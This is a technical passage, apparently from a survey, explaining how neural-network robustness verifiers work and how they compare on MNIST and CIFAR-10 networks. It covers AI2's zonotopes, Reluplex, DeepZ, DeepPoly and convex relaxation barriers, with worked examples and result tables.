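Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network for which two zonotopes succeed where one fails. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Before the ReLUs, its hidden neurons have the values

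h₁ = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and h₂ = 3x₂ + 1.

Call the values after the ReLUs r₁ and r₂. The scores of classes A and B are

s_A = r₁ + 1.1r₂ − 3 and s_B = −r₁ + r₂ + 1.2,

so B leads by 4.2 − 2r₁ − 0.1r₂. The aim is to prove that this lead is always positive.

Writing x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂ gives h₁ = 0.5e₁ − 1.5e₂ and h₂ = 2.5 + 1.5e₂. Only the ReLU on h₁ is unstable. Interval narrowing handles its two cases as follows:

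- **Active, h₁ ≥ 0.** The condition implies e₂ ≤ 1/3. B's lead is 3.95 − e₁ + 2.85e₂, which is at least 3.95 − 1 − 2.85 = 0.1.
- **Inactive, h₁ < 0.** The condition implies e₂ ≥ −1/3, so r₂ lies between 2 and 4. Since r₁ = 0, B's lead is at least 4.2 − 0.4 = 3.8.

Both bounds are positive, so the network's output is always class B. With a single zonotope, the analysis has to merge the two parts before the final layer. Anderson and colleagues report that the output shape then contains the point (1.2, 1.2), where the classes tie. This point corresponds to r₁ = r₂ = 2, which no input produces, because r₁ can reach 2 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and then r₂ is 1. Another zonotope around the two parts could have excluded this point, but the join is computed without regard to how later layers will use its result.

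Keeping more zonotopes does not remove errors that come from the meet. In the four-point example, the active part would still contain (−1, 2), and AI2 could not prove y₁ ≥ 0 even with an unlimited list of zonotopes.

### Checking the label

After the last layer, AI2 computes the meet of the final shape with the negation of the property. If the meet is empty, AI2 has proved the property, because the meet includes every point of the final shape that violates it. In the four-point example, the property is y₂ ≥ y₁, and no point of the final zonotope satisfies its negation, y₂ < y₁.

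For a digit classifier, AI2 checks the correct class against each of the nine other classes. With a zonotope, each check is the subtraction of scores described in the previous section, and the smallest of the nine results is the proved bound on the margin. If AI2 has kept several zonotopes, each must pass all nine checks.

The method also works for properties that combine linear conditions with "and" and "or". Suppose we want to prove that class 3 never has the highest score among three classes, meaning that y₁ ≥ y₃ or y₂ ≥ y₃. The negation is that y₁ < y₃ and y₂ < y₃, and AI2 would compute the meet with both conditions together. Gehr and colleagues describe this general procedure, but their implementation of AI2 accepts only properties whose conditions are all joined by "and".

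### The whole run

The starting shape depends on the robustness region. For the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) with brightening δ = 0.2, the region is exactly the zonotope

(0.6, 0.925 + 0.075e₁, 0.95 + 0.05e₂),

with one error term for each pixel that can change. The image of an 8 described at the start would need 84 error terms.

The full procedure is short. Here it uses the strict definition of robustness, so a tie counts as a failure:

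```
certify(network, region, label L, limit N):
    shapes = [a zonotope that encloses the region]

    for each CAT function f in the network, in order:
        results = []
        for each shape a in shapes:
            if f is an affine map:
                add W·a + b to results
            else:
                for each case (E_i, f_i) of f:
                    part = meet(a, E_i)
                    if part is not empty:
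                        add f_i(part) to results
        while results has more than N shapes:
            find the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres
            replace them with their join
        shapes = results

    for each shape a in shapes:
        for each class j other than L:
            if the lower bound of y_L - y_j over a is not positive:
                return "inconclusive"
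    return "robust"
```

With N = 1, this is the ordinary zonotope analysis, which joins the parts after every ReLU.

Later tools also pass the set through the network layer by layer, but instead of splitting and joining it, they enclose the effect of each ReLU in a single step. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes this as more efficient. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still uses zonotopes this way, adding one error term for each unstable ReLU.

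## What did AI2 prove, and what did it show about trained defences?

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks that classify digits and photographs. They compared the abstract domains with one another and with Reluplex, then used AI2 to evaluate three heuristic defences.

### The networks and the regions

The AI2 paper gives the number of networks as 20 but describes only 19. These include one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones for each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks range from 3 × 20 (three layers of 20 neurons) to 9 × 200 (1,800 neurons). The other three are copies of the MNIST convolutional network, each trained with a different defence.

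The CIFAR-10 convolutional network is the largest, and Gehr and colleagues report that it has 53,000 neurons. If the outputs of pooling layers count as neurons, it has 53,938 and the MNIST convolutional network has 13,798.

Gehr and colleagues took ten images from each dataset and applied six brightening bounds δ (0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085), giving 60 properties per dataset. Each property requires every image in the region to receive the label that the network gives to the original, even if that label is wrong, so the results are not certified accuracies. The difference can be large on photographs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) used the same kind of region on another CIFAR-10 network, which classified only 48 of 100 images correctly. Gehr and colleagues report a test accuracy of at least 90% for all their networks, which would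 be remarkably high for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

The brightening regions are smaller than one might expect from the values of δ. Both datasets store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255. The highest value below 1 is then 254/255, or about 0.996. At δ = 0.001, only pixels of at least 0.999 may brighten, and those are already at 1. The region therefore contains only the original image, so running the network once is enough to check whether it is robust there. At δ = 0.005, only pixels stored as 254 can brighten, by at most about 0.004.

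Even at δ = 0.085, most changes are slight. The image of an 8 described at the start has 84 bright pixels and roughly 10^1154 perturbed versions, which works out to about 10^13.7 possible values per bright pixel. Since 64-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2^−53 apart, a typical bright pixel can brighten by only about 0.006.

### Results for boxes and zonotopes

On the MNIST convolutional network, boxes proved nothing at δ = 0.025 or above. Zonotopes proved 80% of the properties, or eight images out of ten, at both 0.025 and 0.045. The boxes' failures on those eight images were therefore false alarms. The two domains were closer on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, where they proved the same properties at 0.065 and 0.085.

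AI2 proved fewer properties on both networks as δ increased. Gehr and colleagues expected this because a larger region is more likely to contain an adversarial example. But a larger region also makes the shapes looser, and AI2's results alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

Gehr and colleagues tested sets of zonotopes on the 9 × 200 networks. The table gives the number of properties proved out of 60:

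| Network | Boxes | Single zonotopes | Sets of up to 64 zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 11 | 43 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 200 | 25 | 35 | At least 39 |

Boxes proved nothing above δ = 0.005 on the MNIST network, so ten of their 11 proofs were presumably the trivial ones at δ = 0.001. Zonotopes were a real improvement on boxes, but keeping 64 of them instead of one added little on MNIST. The exact gain from keeping 64 is uncertain. Gehr and colleagues also report that sets of 64 proved more properties than single zonotopes at each of the four largest bounds, which would bring the total for sets of 64 to at least 47.

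On a server with 512 GB of memory, AI2 finished within a minute and a half per property on the MNIST convolutional network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 one. On the fully connected MNIST networks, it took less than ten seconds on average with single zonotopes and a few minutes at most with sets of them. Verification has since become faster. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) reports average times of 0.5 to 3.6 seconds per image on a desktop computer, though for different MNIST networks.

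Gehr and colleagues report no results for polyhedra because they took several days even on the smallest networks. Speed is still a reason to prefer simpler shapes. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found that DeepPoly, an analysis based on a restricted kind of polyhedron, took about eight times as long as zonotopes on one MNIST task, and left it out of the main experiments.

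### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex searches for an adversarial example and proves robustness by showing that none exists. It gives each neuron two variables, h for the value before the ReLU and r for the value after. It writes the affine maps as linear equations, and the region and the error it is searching for as limits on the variables.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a linear program. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, keeps the equations true while it moves variables back within their limits. Reluplex does the same, but also lets r differ from ReLU(h) and repairs the mismatch later.

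Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network in which h₁ = x, h₂ = −x and the output is y = r₁ + r₂. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. The equation y = r₁ + r₂ no longer holds, so Reluplex sets r₁ to 0.5.
3. Now r₁ is 0.5 but h₁ is still 0. Reluplex repairs the ReLU by setting h₁ to 0.5.
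4. The remaining equations give x = 0.5 and h₂ = −0.5. Since ReLU(−0.5) = 0, which is already the value of r₂, everything fits.

Reluplex found the input 0.5 without considering the active and inactive cases separately. On harder problems, repairing one ReLU can break another. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, Reluplex split the problem into an active and an inactive case after repairing the same ReLU five times, then searched each case.

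Splitting makes the method complete, since fixing every ReLU leaves only linear programs. It also makes the method slow, because each split can double the number of cases. Reluplex avoids most of these cases by narrowing the variables' ranges as it goes, which shows that many ReLUs can only be active or only inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs and five inputs, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. Even so, proving one property for 41 of these networks took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total.

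Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been much slower. They monitored the rounding errors, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

### AI2 and Reluplex on the same networks

Gehr and colleagues ran both tools on the seven fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, Reluplex typically finished within a few minutes and proved almost as many properties as AI2. It crashed on some of them, which explains the small difference. On the two largest networks, the number of properties proved out of 60 was very different:

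| MNIST network | Neurons | AI2, sets of up to 64 zonotopes | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 200 | 1,200 | 57 | 3 |
| 9 × 200 | 1,800 | 45 | 0 |

They then removed the time limit and gave Reluplex properties that AI2 had already proved. It often needed more than 24 hours.

AI2 was clearly better at proving robustness on these networks, but of the two tools, only Reluplex can find counterexamples, which the table omits. Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the properties on the 9 × 200 network. If both tools worked correctly, those properties were among the 15 that AI2 did not prove, and no verifier could have proved them because they are false.

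At least some of Reluplex's failures seem to come from the way the software handled large networks, not from the exponential number of cases. Ten of the 60 regions appear to contain a single image, so every ReLU has a known state and there are no cases to split. Reluplex still proved none of these ten on the 9 × 200 network.

Other complete verifiers, including that of Tjeng and colleagues, did better on large networks. RefineZono, a later verifier described by Urban and Miné, combines the two approaches. It starts with zonotopes and, if they are inconclusive, passes the bounds they produced to an exact solver. It is complete, and on an MNIST network with 150 neurons it was faster than the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

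### Three defences, measured along a line

For the comparison of defences, Gehr and colleagues trained the MNIST convolutional network again with each of three methods. One was the FGSM regularisation of Goodfellow and colleagues, which minimises the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ ℓ(θ, x, L) + ½ ℓ(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ), L).

This had reduced the error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9% on an MNIST network of their own. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) introduced another method, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. The last method was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

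The robustness region was neither the brightening region nor an ℓ∞ ball. Gehr and colleagues used the line along which FGSM moves the image:

{ x + t · ρ : 0 ≤ t ≤ δ }, where ρ is the FGSM direction for that network and image.

If the image is (0.5, 0.2, 0.7), the direction is (1, −1, 1) and δ is 0.1, the line runs from (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.8). A line is a zonotope with one error term, so AI2 can represent it exactly.

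They picked 20 images at random. For each image and network, they ran a six-step binary search for the largest δ for which AI2 could prove the line robust, and called this δ the verified bound.

| Training | Mean verified bound over 20 images |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.026 |
| FGSM regularisation | 0.031 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 0.042 |
| PGD training | 0.209 |

The PGD-trained network had the highest verified bound for all 20 images. If each of the four networks were equally likely to come first on any image, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion, so luck in the choice of images cannot explain its lead. The differences between the other three networks are much less certain. If the search started with the range 0 to 1, six steps would locate each bound only to within about 0.016, more than the gap between 0.026 and 0.031.

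Gehr and colleagues trained only one network per defence, so the experiment does not show how much the result would change if they retrained each network. They also trained the networks for different lengths of time: 40 passes through the data for FGSM regularisation, 12 for the ensemble method and 10,000 training steps for PGD.

### What a proof along the line covers

The undefended network classified one image of a 0 as a 9 after FGSM altered it with ε = 0.3. AI2 proved that FGSM could not fool the PGD-trained network on this image at any ε from 0 to 0.3. Testing a single ε requires only one run of the network on the altered image, so the proof was useful because it covered every value in the range.

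The proof covers no other attack, because it says nothing about images off the line. An invented network with two inputs shows how much this can matter. Let the original input be (0, 0) and the margin be

m(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂ − 30·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1).

Near the original input the ReLU is inactive, and the margin falls fastest if both inputs rise together. FGSM therefore moves along the points (t, t), where the margin is 1 − 2t, and the network classifies these points correctly for every t below 0.5. But at (0.1, −0.1) the ReLU is active, and the margin is 1 − 30 × 0.1 = −2. The ℓ∞ ball contains an adversarial example once its radius reaches 0.067.

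The overfitting to FGSM that Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 also occurs on MNIST. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports an FGSM-trained MNIST network that misclassified 4.3% of images under FGSM, but 40.6% when the attack began with a small random step. A long verified line on such a network would be weak evidence that the network resists other attacks.

### Robustness and ease of proof

The verified bound is also only a lower bound on how far the network is robust along the line. For the weaker defences, the true bounds may well be much higher, because AI2's shapes are loose. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that four MNIST networks trained with the ensemble method misclassified between 5.4% and 14% of images under FGSM. The training used ε = 0.3, far beyond the mean verified bound of 0.042. However, these were different networks from the ones AI2 tested, and FGSM checks only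 the far end of the line, so there could still be errors closer to the image.

The bound also depends on the verifier. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepZ, a successor to AI2 with a ReLU rule designed for zonotopes. On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, they found AI2 slower and significantly less precise than DeepZ. They attributed this to AI2's general-purpose ReLU rule, which relies on joins. With DeepZ, the verified bounds in the comparison of defences could have been higher, by a factor that might differ between networks.

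An upper bound would have helped to show whether networks with low certified figures were less robust or just harder to verify. A NIPS reviewer of *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) suggested running PGD on the networks for this purpose. The check is even easier on a line, where trying a thousand evenly spaced values of t would probably reveal any sizeable stretch where the label changes. Gehr and colleagues could have reported the first value where it changed next to the verified bound.

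In a short summary of their work, Gehr and colleagues say the defended networks differ in "how amenable they are to verification", which is more cautious than saying that some are more robust. Other evidence suggests that at least part of the PGD-trained network's lead reflects real robustness. Carlini and colleagues had used Reluplex to show that PGD training moved the nearest adversarial examples about four times further away on a small MNIST network. But a higher verified bound along one line does not show that the network is safe, and the advantage does not always extend to the full ball. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ proved hardly more for their PGD-trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 than for the undefended one.

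### Small samples and easy digits

The brightening experiments used ten images per dataset. If a verifier succeeds on eight of ten randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on all images runs from about 44% to 97%. Testing each image at six bounds gives 60 properties but adds little information, because the six regions for each image are nested. An image that is robust at δ = 0.085 must also be robust at the five smaller bounds.

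Every brightening region lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ, so a proof for the ball would also cover brightening, but a proof for brightening does not cover the ball. On MNIST the difference is large. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1. Brightening cannot change these pixels, whereas an attacker who can use the full ball can turn the whole black background grey. The radii were also small. One NIPS reviewer called 0.085 very small for MNIST, where studies of adversarial examples typically use 0.3.

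MNIST is also an unusually easy test of ℓ∞ robustness. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can push only about 6% of an average digit's pixels across the midpoint between black and white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that rounding every pixel to black or white kept an ordinary network's error rate to at most 11.4% under iterative FGSM. Photographs have no comparably simple fix, so a defence that leads by a wide margin on MNIST may lead by much less on photographs.

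## Why does a proof fail on a network that seems robust, and how have relaxations been tightened?

Networks trained with PGD often withstand attacks on the full ℓ∞ ball, yet early verifiers proved few of their test images robust. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured this gap on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained one network with PGD and another by certified training, which minimises a proved bound on the worst-case loss. At ε = 0.1, both networks had similar accuracy under attack, but a fast verifier certified far fewer images for the PGD-trained one. The table converts their error rates to accuracies:

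| Training | No attack | PGD attack | Proved by a fast verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.67% | 84.14% | 28.66% |
| Certified | 95.91% | 86.61% | 81.68% |

A low certified accuracy could mean PGD had missed many adversarial examples. Salman and colleagues therefore also ran the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of one hour per image. It proved 65.63% of the images robust on the PGD-trained network, so at least 37 of the 55 percentage points between the attack and the fast verifier came from loose bounds. It found adversarial examples for only 0.4% of the images beyond those PGD had already broken. About 18% of the images were still undecided after an hour.

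DeepZ, the successor to AI2, showed a similar pattern. On a fully connected network that Singh and colleagues trained with PGD at ε = 0.3, it proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04, the largest radius tested but far below the training radius. On a small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, it proved 95% when the network was trained with DiffAI, a certified training method, and fewer when it was trained with PGD.

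### How the error builds up

An affine map adds no error to a zonotope or a set of linear inequalities, so the loss of precision comes from unstable ReLUs. The graph of a ReLU is a bent line, and any convex shape around it includes input-output pairs that the neuron never produces.

The errors of many neurons can add up. Suppose a layer has 100 unstable ReLUs whose inputs range from −0.1 to 0.1, and each contributes to a class score with a weight of size 0.1. DeepZ adds an error term of up to ±0.025 to each ReLU's output. It treats the 100 errors as independent, so in the worst case they all shift the score in the same direction, by a total of 100 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.25. In the real network the neurons depend on the same pixels, so there may be no image that produces all the worst-case errors at once.

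Loose bounds in one layer then cause more error in the next. If a verifier overestimates the range of a neuron's input, it has to enclose a longer piece of the bent line. It may also treat a stable ReLU as unstable and introduce an unnecessary error. Salman and colleagues point out that this could be a serious problem for very deep networks.

PGD training evaluates the loss at individual images, so it does nothing to keep a verifier's ranges narrow. Certified training penalises wide ranges directly, which probably explains much of the difference between the two networks. However, PGD training does not create the problem, since Salman and colleagues found similar gaps for networks with ordinary training and even random weights.

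### Enclosing a single ReLU

Let h be the input of an unstable ReLU and r its output, where h lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. The possible pairs (h, r) form a line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). A relaxation encloses this line in a larger shape. The examples below use l = −1 and u = 2.

A box allows every r from 0 to u for every h. Its area is u(u − l), or 6 in the example.

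DeepZ uses a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two slanted sides of slope λ. The lower slanted side is r = λh. The upper side has to pass above both ends of the bent line, which leads to two cases:

- If λ is at most u/(u − l), the upper side passes through (u, u), and the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l). This shrinks as λ grows.
- If λ is larger than that, the upper side passes through (l, 0), and the area is −λl(u − l). This grows with λ.

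The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u − l). DeepZ writes the output as

r = λh + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

where e_new is a new error term between −1 and 1. In the example λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3, so r = (2/3)h + 1/3 + (1/3)e_new, and the area is 2. The output keeps the error terms of h, which can still cancel in later layers. The rule also takes only one step per existing error term, whereas AI2 has to compute a meet and a join.

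DeepZ can be less precise than AI2, however. In the four-point example, h₁ ranges from −2 to 2, so DeepZ replaces its ReLU output with 0.5h₁ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄. The lower bound on y₂ − y₁ is then −0.5, so the proof fails, whereas AI2 obtained the exact bound of zero.

The smallest convex shape around the bent line is a triangle, given by three inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ h and r ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

Its area is −ul/2, or 1 in the example. Using all three inequalities for every neuron requires solving linear programs, which is slow for large networks.

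*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly a year after DeepZ. DeepPoly keeps the upper line and only one of the two lower lines, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. With r ≥ 0 the area is u(u − l)/2, and with r ≥ h it is −l(u − l)/2. In the example these are 3 and 1.5, so DeepPoly keeps r ≥ h. CROWN, a verifier from 2018, also uses one upper and one lower line and adapts the slope of the lower line to each neuron. Any slope α from 0 to 1 is sound, because αh is never greater than ReLU(h).

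| Relaxation | Area for l = −1, u = 2 | Range of r it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 6 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepZ | 2 | −2/3 to 2 |
| DeepPoly | 1.5 | −1 to 2 |
| Triangle | 1 | 0 to 2 |

A smaller area does not guarantee a better final bound. DeepPoly's shape is smaller than DeepZ's here, but it allows r to fall to −1, which a ReLU can never output. Which shape gives the better bound depends on how later layers use r.

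### Substituting back to the input

DeepPoly and CROWN bound a neuron by replacing each variable with its linear bound, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first two layers compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, r₁ = ReLU(h₁), r₂ = ReLU(h₂), and h₃ = r₁ + r₂.

Both h₁ and h₂ range from −2 to 2. The two possible lower lines have equal areas, and DeepPoly picks zero:

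0 ≤ r₁ ≤ 0.5h₁ + 1 and 0 ≤ r₂ ≤ 0.5h₂ + 1.

Adding the largest values of r₁ and r₂ would give h₃ ≤ 4. Substitution gives a better bound, because x₂ cancels:

h₃ ≤ 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

If a variable has a negative weight, DeepPoly substitutes its lower bound when computing an upper bound, and its upper bound when computing a lower bound. For h₄ = r₁ − r₂, the upper bound is 0.5h₁ + 1 − 0, which is at most 2.

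The example also shows how an early error can spread. DeepPoly finds that h₃ lies between 0 and 3, so the next ReLU is stable and adds no error. With DeepZ,

h₃ = 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄,

which ranges from −1 to 3. DeepZ therefore treats the next ReLU as unstable and has to add another error term.

The network's final scores are s_A = r₃ + r₄ + 1 and s_B = r₄, where r₃ and r₄ are the ReLUs of h₃ and h₄, so class A leads by r₃ + 1. DeepPoly proves a lead of at least 1, which is the true minimum, while DeepZ proves only 0.25. If the constant in s_A were 0.5 instead of 1, DeepPoly would still prove that A always wins, but DeepZ would not.

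DeepPoly keeps a single lower line per neuron because the number of combinations would otherwise grow exponentially. With two lower lines each for r₁ and r₂, there would be four lower bounds for h₃. A neuron with 100 such inputs, all with positive weights, would have 2^100 lower bounds. Even with one line, substitution is the slowest part of the analysis. For one neuron in a network with L layers of at most n neurons, it takes on the order of n²L steps. To save time, an analyst can stop the substitution at an intermediate layer and accept looser bounds.

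### What DeepZ and DeepPoly proved

The best-known DeepZ result is for a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties, taking an average of 133 seconds for each. Singh and colleagues had trained this network with DiffAI, so the result does not show that DeepZ can certify every network of that size. They also used only the first 100 test images.

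DeepPoly matched that figure and was more precise on most other networks:

| Network, hidden units | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,810 | Ordinary | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 4,106 | Ordinary | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 | DiffAI | 0.12 | 53% | 70% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
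| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,500 | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 | DiffAI | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

The largest difference was on a fully connected MNIST network that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. At ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the network's properties and DeepZ proved 1%. The networks where DeepZ did slightly better had certified training and were tested at moderate radii, so DeepPoly had little error to remove.

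DeepPoly was up to seven times faster on the fully connected networks but slower on the convolutional ones, taking 400 seconds compared with 133 on the largest. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives only a few inputs, and analysis with zonotopes makes better use of this. The CIFAR-10 result is for a radius of 0.008, about a quarter of the 8/255 commonly used in attacks.

Singh and colleagues also counted unstable ReLUs in two fully connected MNIST networks. DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ in both, as one would expect if tighter bounds in early layers prevent errors in later ones.

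Both verifiers allow for rounding errors. They store each coefficient as a small interval and round its lower end down and its upper end up, so the true value stays inside. Fast-Lin, a similar verifier, proves the same properties as DeepZ on fully connected ReLU networks, but it is not sound for floating-point arithmetic.

### Zonotopes for loops and pairs of inputs

Zonotopes are still useful after DeepPoly, because DeepPoly's linear bounds refer back to the network's inputs and are hard to use as standalone shapes. This matters for networks with loops. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing.

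An ordinary analysis of such a loop joins the shapes from all the iterations, so the result includes many intermediate values that the network never returns. Müller and colleagues proved that the joins are unnecessary for these networks. An analyser can apply the layer repeatedly until the new shape lies inside the previous one, at which point the new shape contains every possible final value.

Checking whether one DeepPoly shape lies inside another is intractable. The check is also difficult for ordinary zonotopes, which gain error terms on every pass. Even an approximate check takes at least on the order of p⁶ steps for a layer of p neurons. Müller and colleagues designed a fixed-size zonotope that reduces this to about p³ steps, or roughly a million instead of a trillion for 100 neurons. Their verifier, Craft, reached certified accuracies 25% higher than earlier tools on these networks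 and ran about 100 times faster.

Another recent use is global robustness, which covers all inputs rather than only those near a given input. Nearby inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary always receive different labels, so the property has to allow for exceptions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* requires two nearby inputs to receive the same label only if the network is highly confident about both. An earlier definition required the same label whenever the network was confident about one of them, and the paper reports that this requirement can fail even for networks that seem secure.

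A verifier for this property has to compare two runs of the network. Suppose x and x′ can each be anything from 0 to 1 but differ by at most 0.01, and a neuron multiplies its input by 3. If the verifier analyses the runs separately, each result ranges from 0 to 3, so it can only bound their difference by 3. A differential zonotope encloses the difference directly, which is at most 0.03. The verifier propagates it through the layers together with the zonotopes for the two runs. A ReLU cannot increase the difference between two numbers, so the bound can stay small.

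The resulting tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50 each, while the previous best tool managed 15 ReLUs in total. These networks are still far smaller than those that DeepZ can check for local robustness. A proof assistant has checked the main soundness results.

### The single-neuron barrier

Boxes, DeepZ, DeepPoly and triangles all relate a ReLU's output only to that ReLU's input. No convex relaxation with this restriction can be tighter than the triangle. Salman and colleagues therefore tested how much verifiers would gain from using triangles as well as possible.

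They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, to find the lowest and highest input that the triangles in earlier layers allowed. With these bounds they then solved one more linear program for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. For the networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the certified accuracies were:

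| Training and radius | Fast verifier | Best use of triangles | Exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | At least 65.63% |
| Ordinary, ε = 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | At least 51.33% |
| Certified, ε = 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% |

This computation raised the certified accuracy of the PGD-trained network by about ten points but still left it at least 27 points too low. Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. The barrier had little effect on the network with certified training, where even the fast verifier was within four points of the exact answer.

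Several verifiers of the time worked on the dual problem, a standard reformulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that these verifiers face the same barrier, because the best bound from the dual equals the best bound from the triangles, even if the verifier starts from the original, unrelaxed problem.

For ten MNIST images, they also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify and the smallest at which PGD found an adversarial example. On networks trained normally or with PGD, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. Some of that difference may come from PGD missing closer adversarial examples. The accuracies in the table are stronger evidence, because the exact verifier separates the two kinds of error.

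### Constraints on several neurons

A small example shows what the triangle misses. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be written as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and it is never more than 1. The input of the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper line is r ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. The bound on the whole expression is then 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. At that point the ReLU's input is 0 and its real output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5.

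The inequality r ≤ 1 − x₂ also holds for every input, and it rearranges to x₂ + r ≤ 1. The triangle cannot express this inequality because it involves x₂ on its own, not just the difference x₁ − x₂. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses constraints of this kind, which relate a neuron's output to the separate values that enter it. In its experiments, a fast verifier with these constraints proved more than the strongest possible verifier based on triangles.

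Another way past the barrier is to enclose several ReLUs together. In DeepPoly's example network, separate triangles allow r₁ + r₂ to reach 3, because each output could be 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The true maximum is 2, because the ReLU inputs h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ must lie in the diamond |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2. Separate triangles don't include this constraint, but a verifier can find the bound r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2 by computing the convex hull of the two ReLU inputs and two outputs together.

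*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes k-ReLU as the first multi-neuron relaxation. It takes groups of at most k unstable ReLUs and encloses each group jointly. The verifier kPoly uses this method, and the later verifier PRIMA computes approximate hulls so that it can handle more groups. These relaxations are more precise in practice but take much more computation.

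Grouping unstable ReLUs does not always help. The network for max(x₁, x₂) has only one, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle and gives a bound of 1.5 for every k. Mao and colleagues therefore study a stronger version that can also use the values of stable neurons. This version derives r ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound of 1. They repeat the construction to bound the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 exactly, treating only one ReLU in each layer this way.

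### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Baader and others that no ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square has exact triangle bounds. By contrast, any piecewise linear function of a single input can be computed by some network whose triangle bounds are exact.

Multi-neuron relaxations can express much more. Mao and colleagues proved that for every continuous piecewise linear function, some ReLU network computes it and has exact bounds when the verifier encloses each layer as a whole. This is not yet a practical method, because their construction adds neurons that clip the output to its exact range, and one has to know that range before building the network.

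For networks as they come, multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier of their own. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. After the first layer, the outputs u₁ and u₂ can lie in three places:

- the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- the line from (1, 0) to (2, 0)
- the line from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

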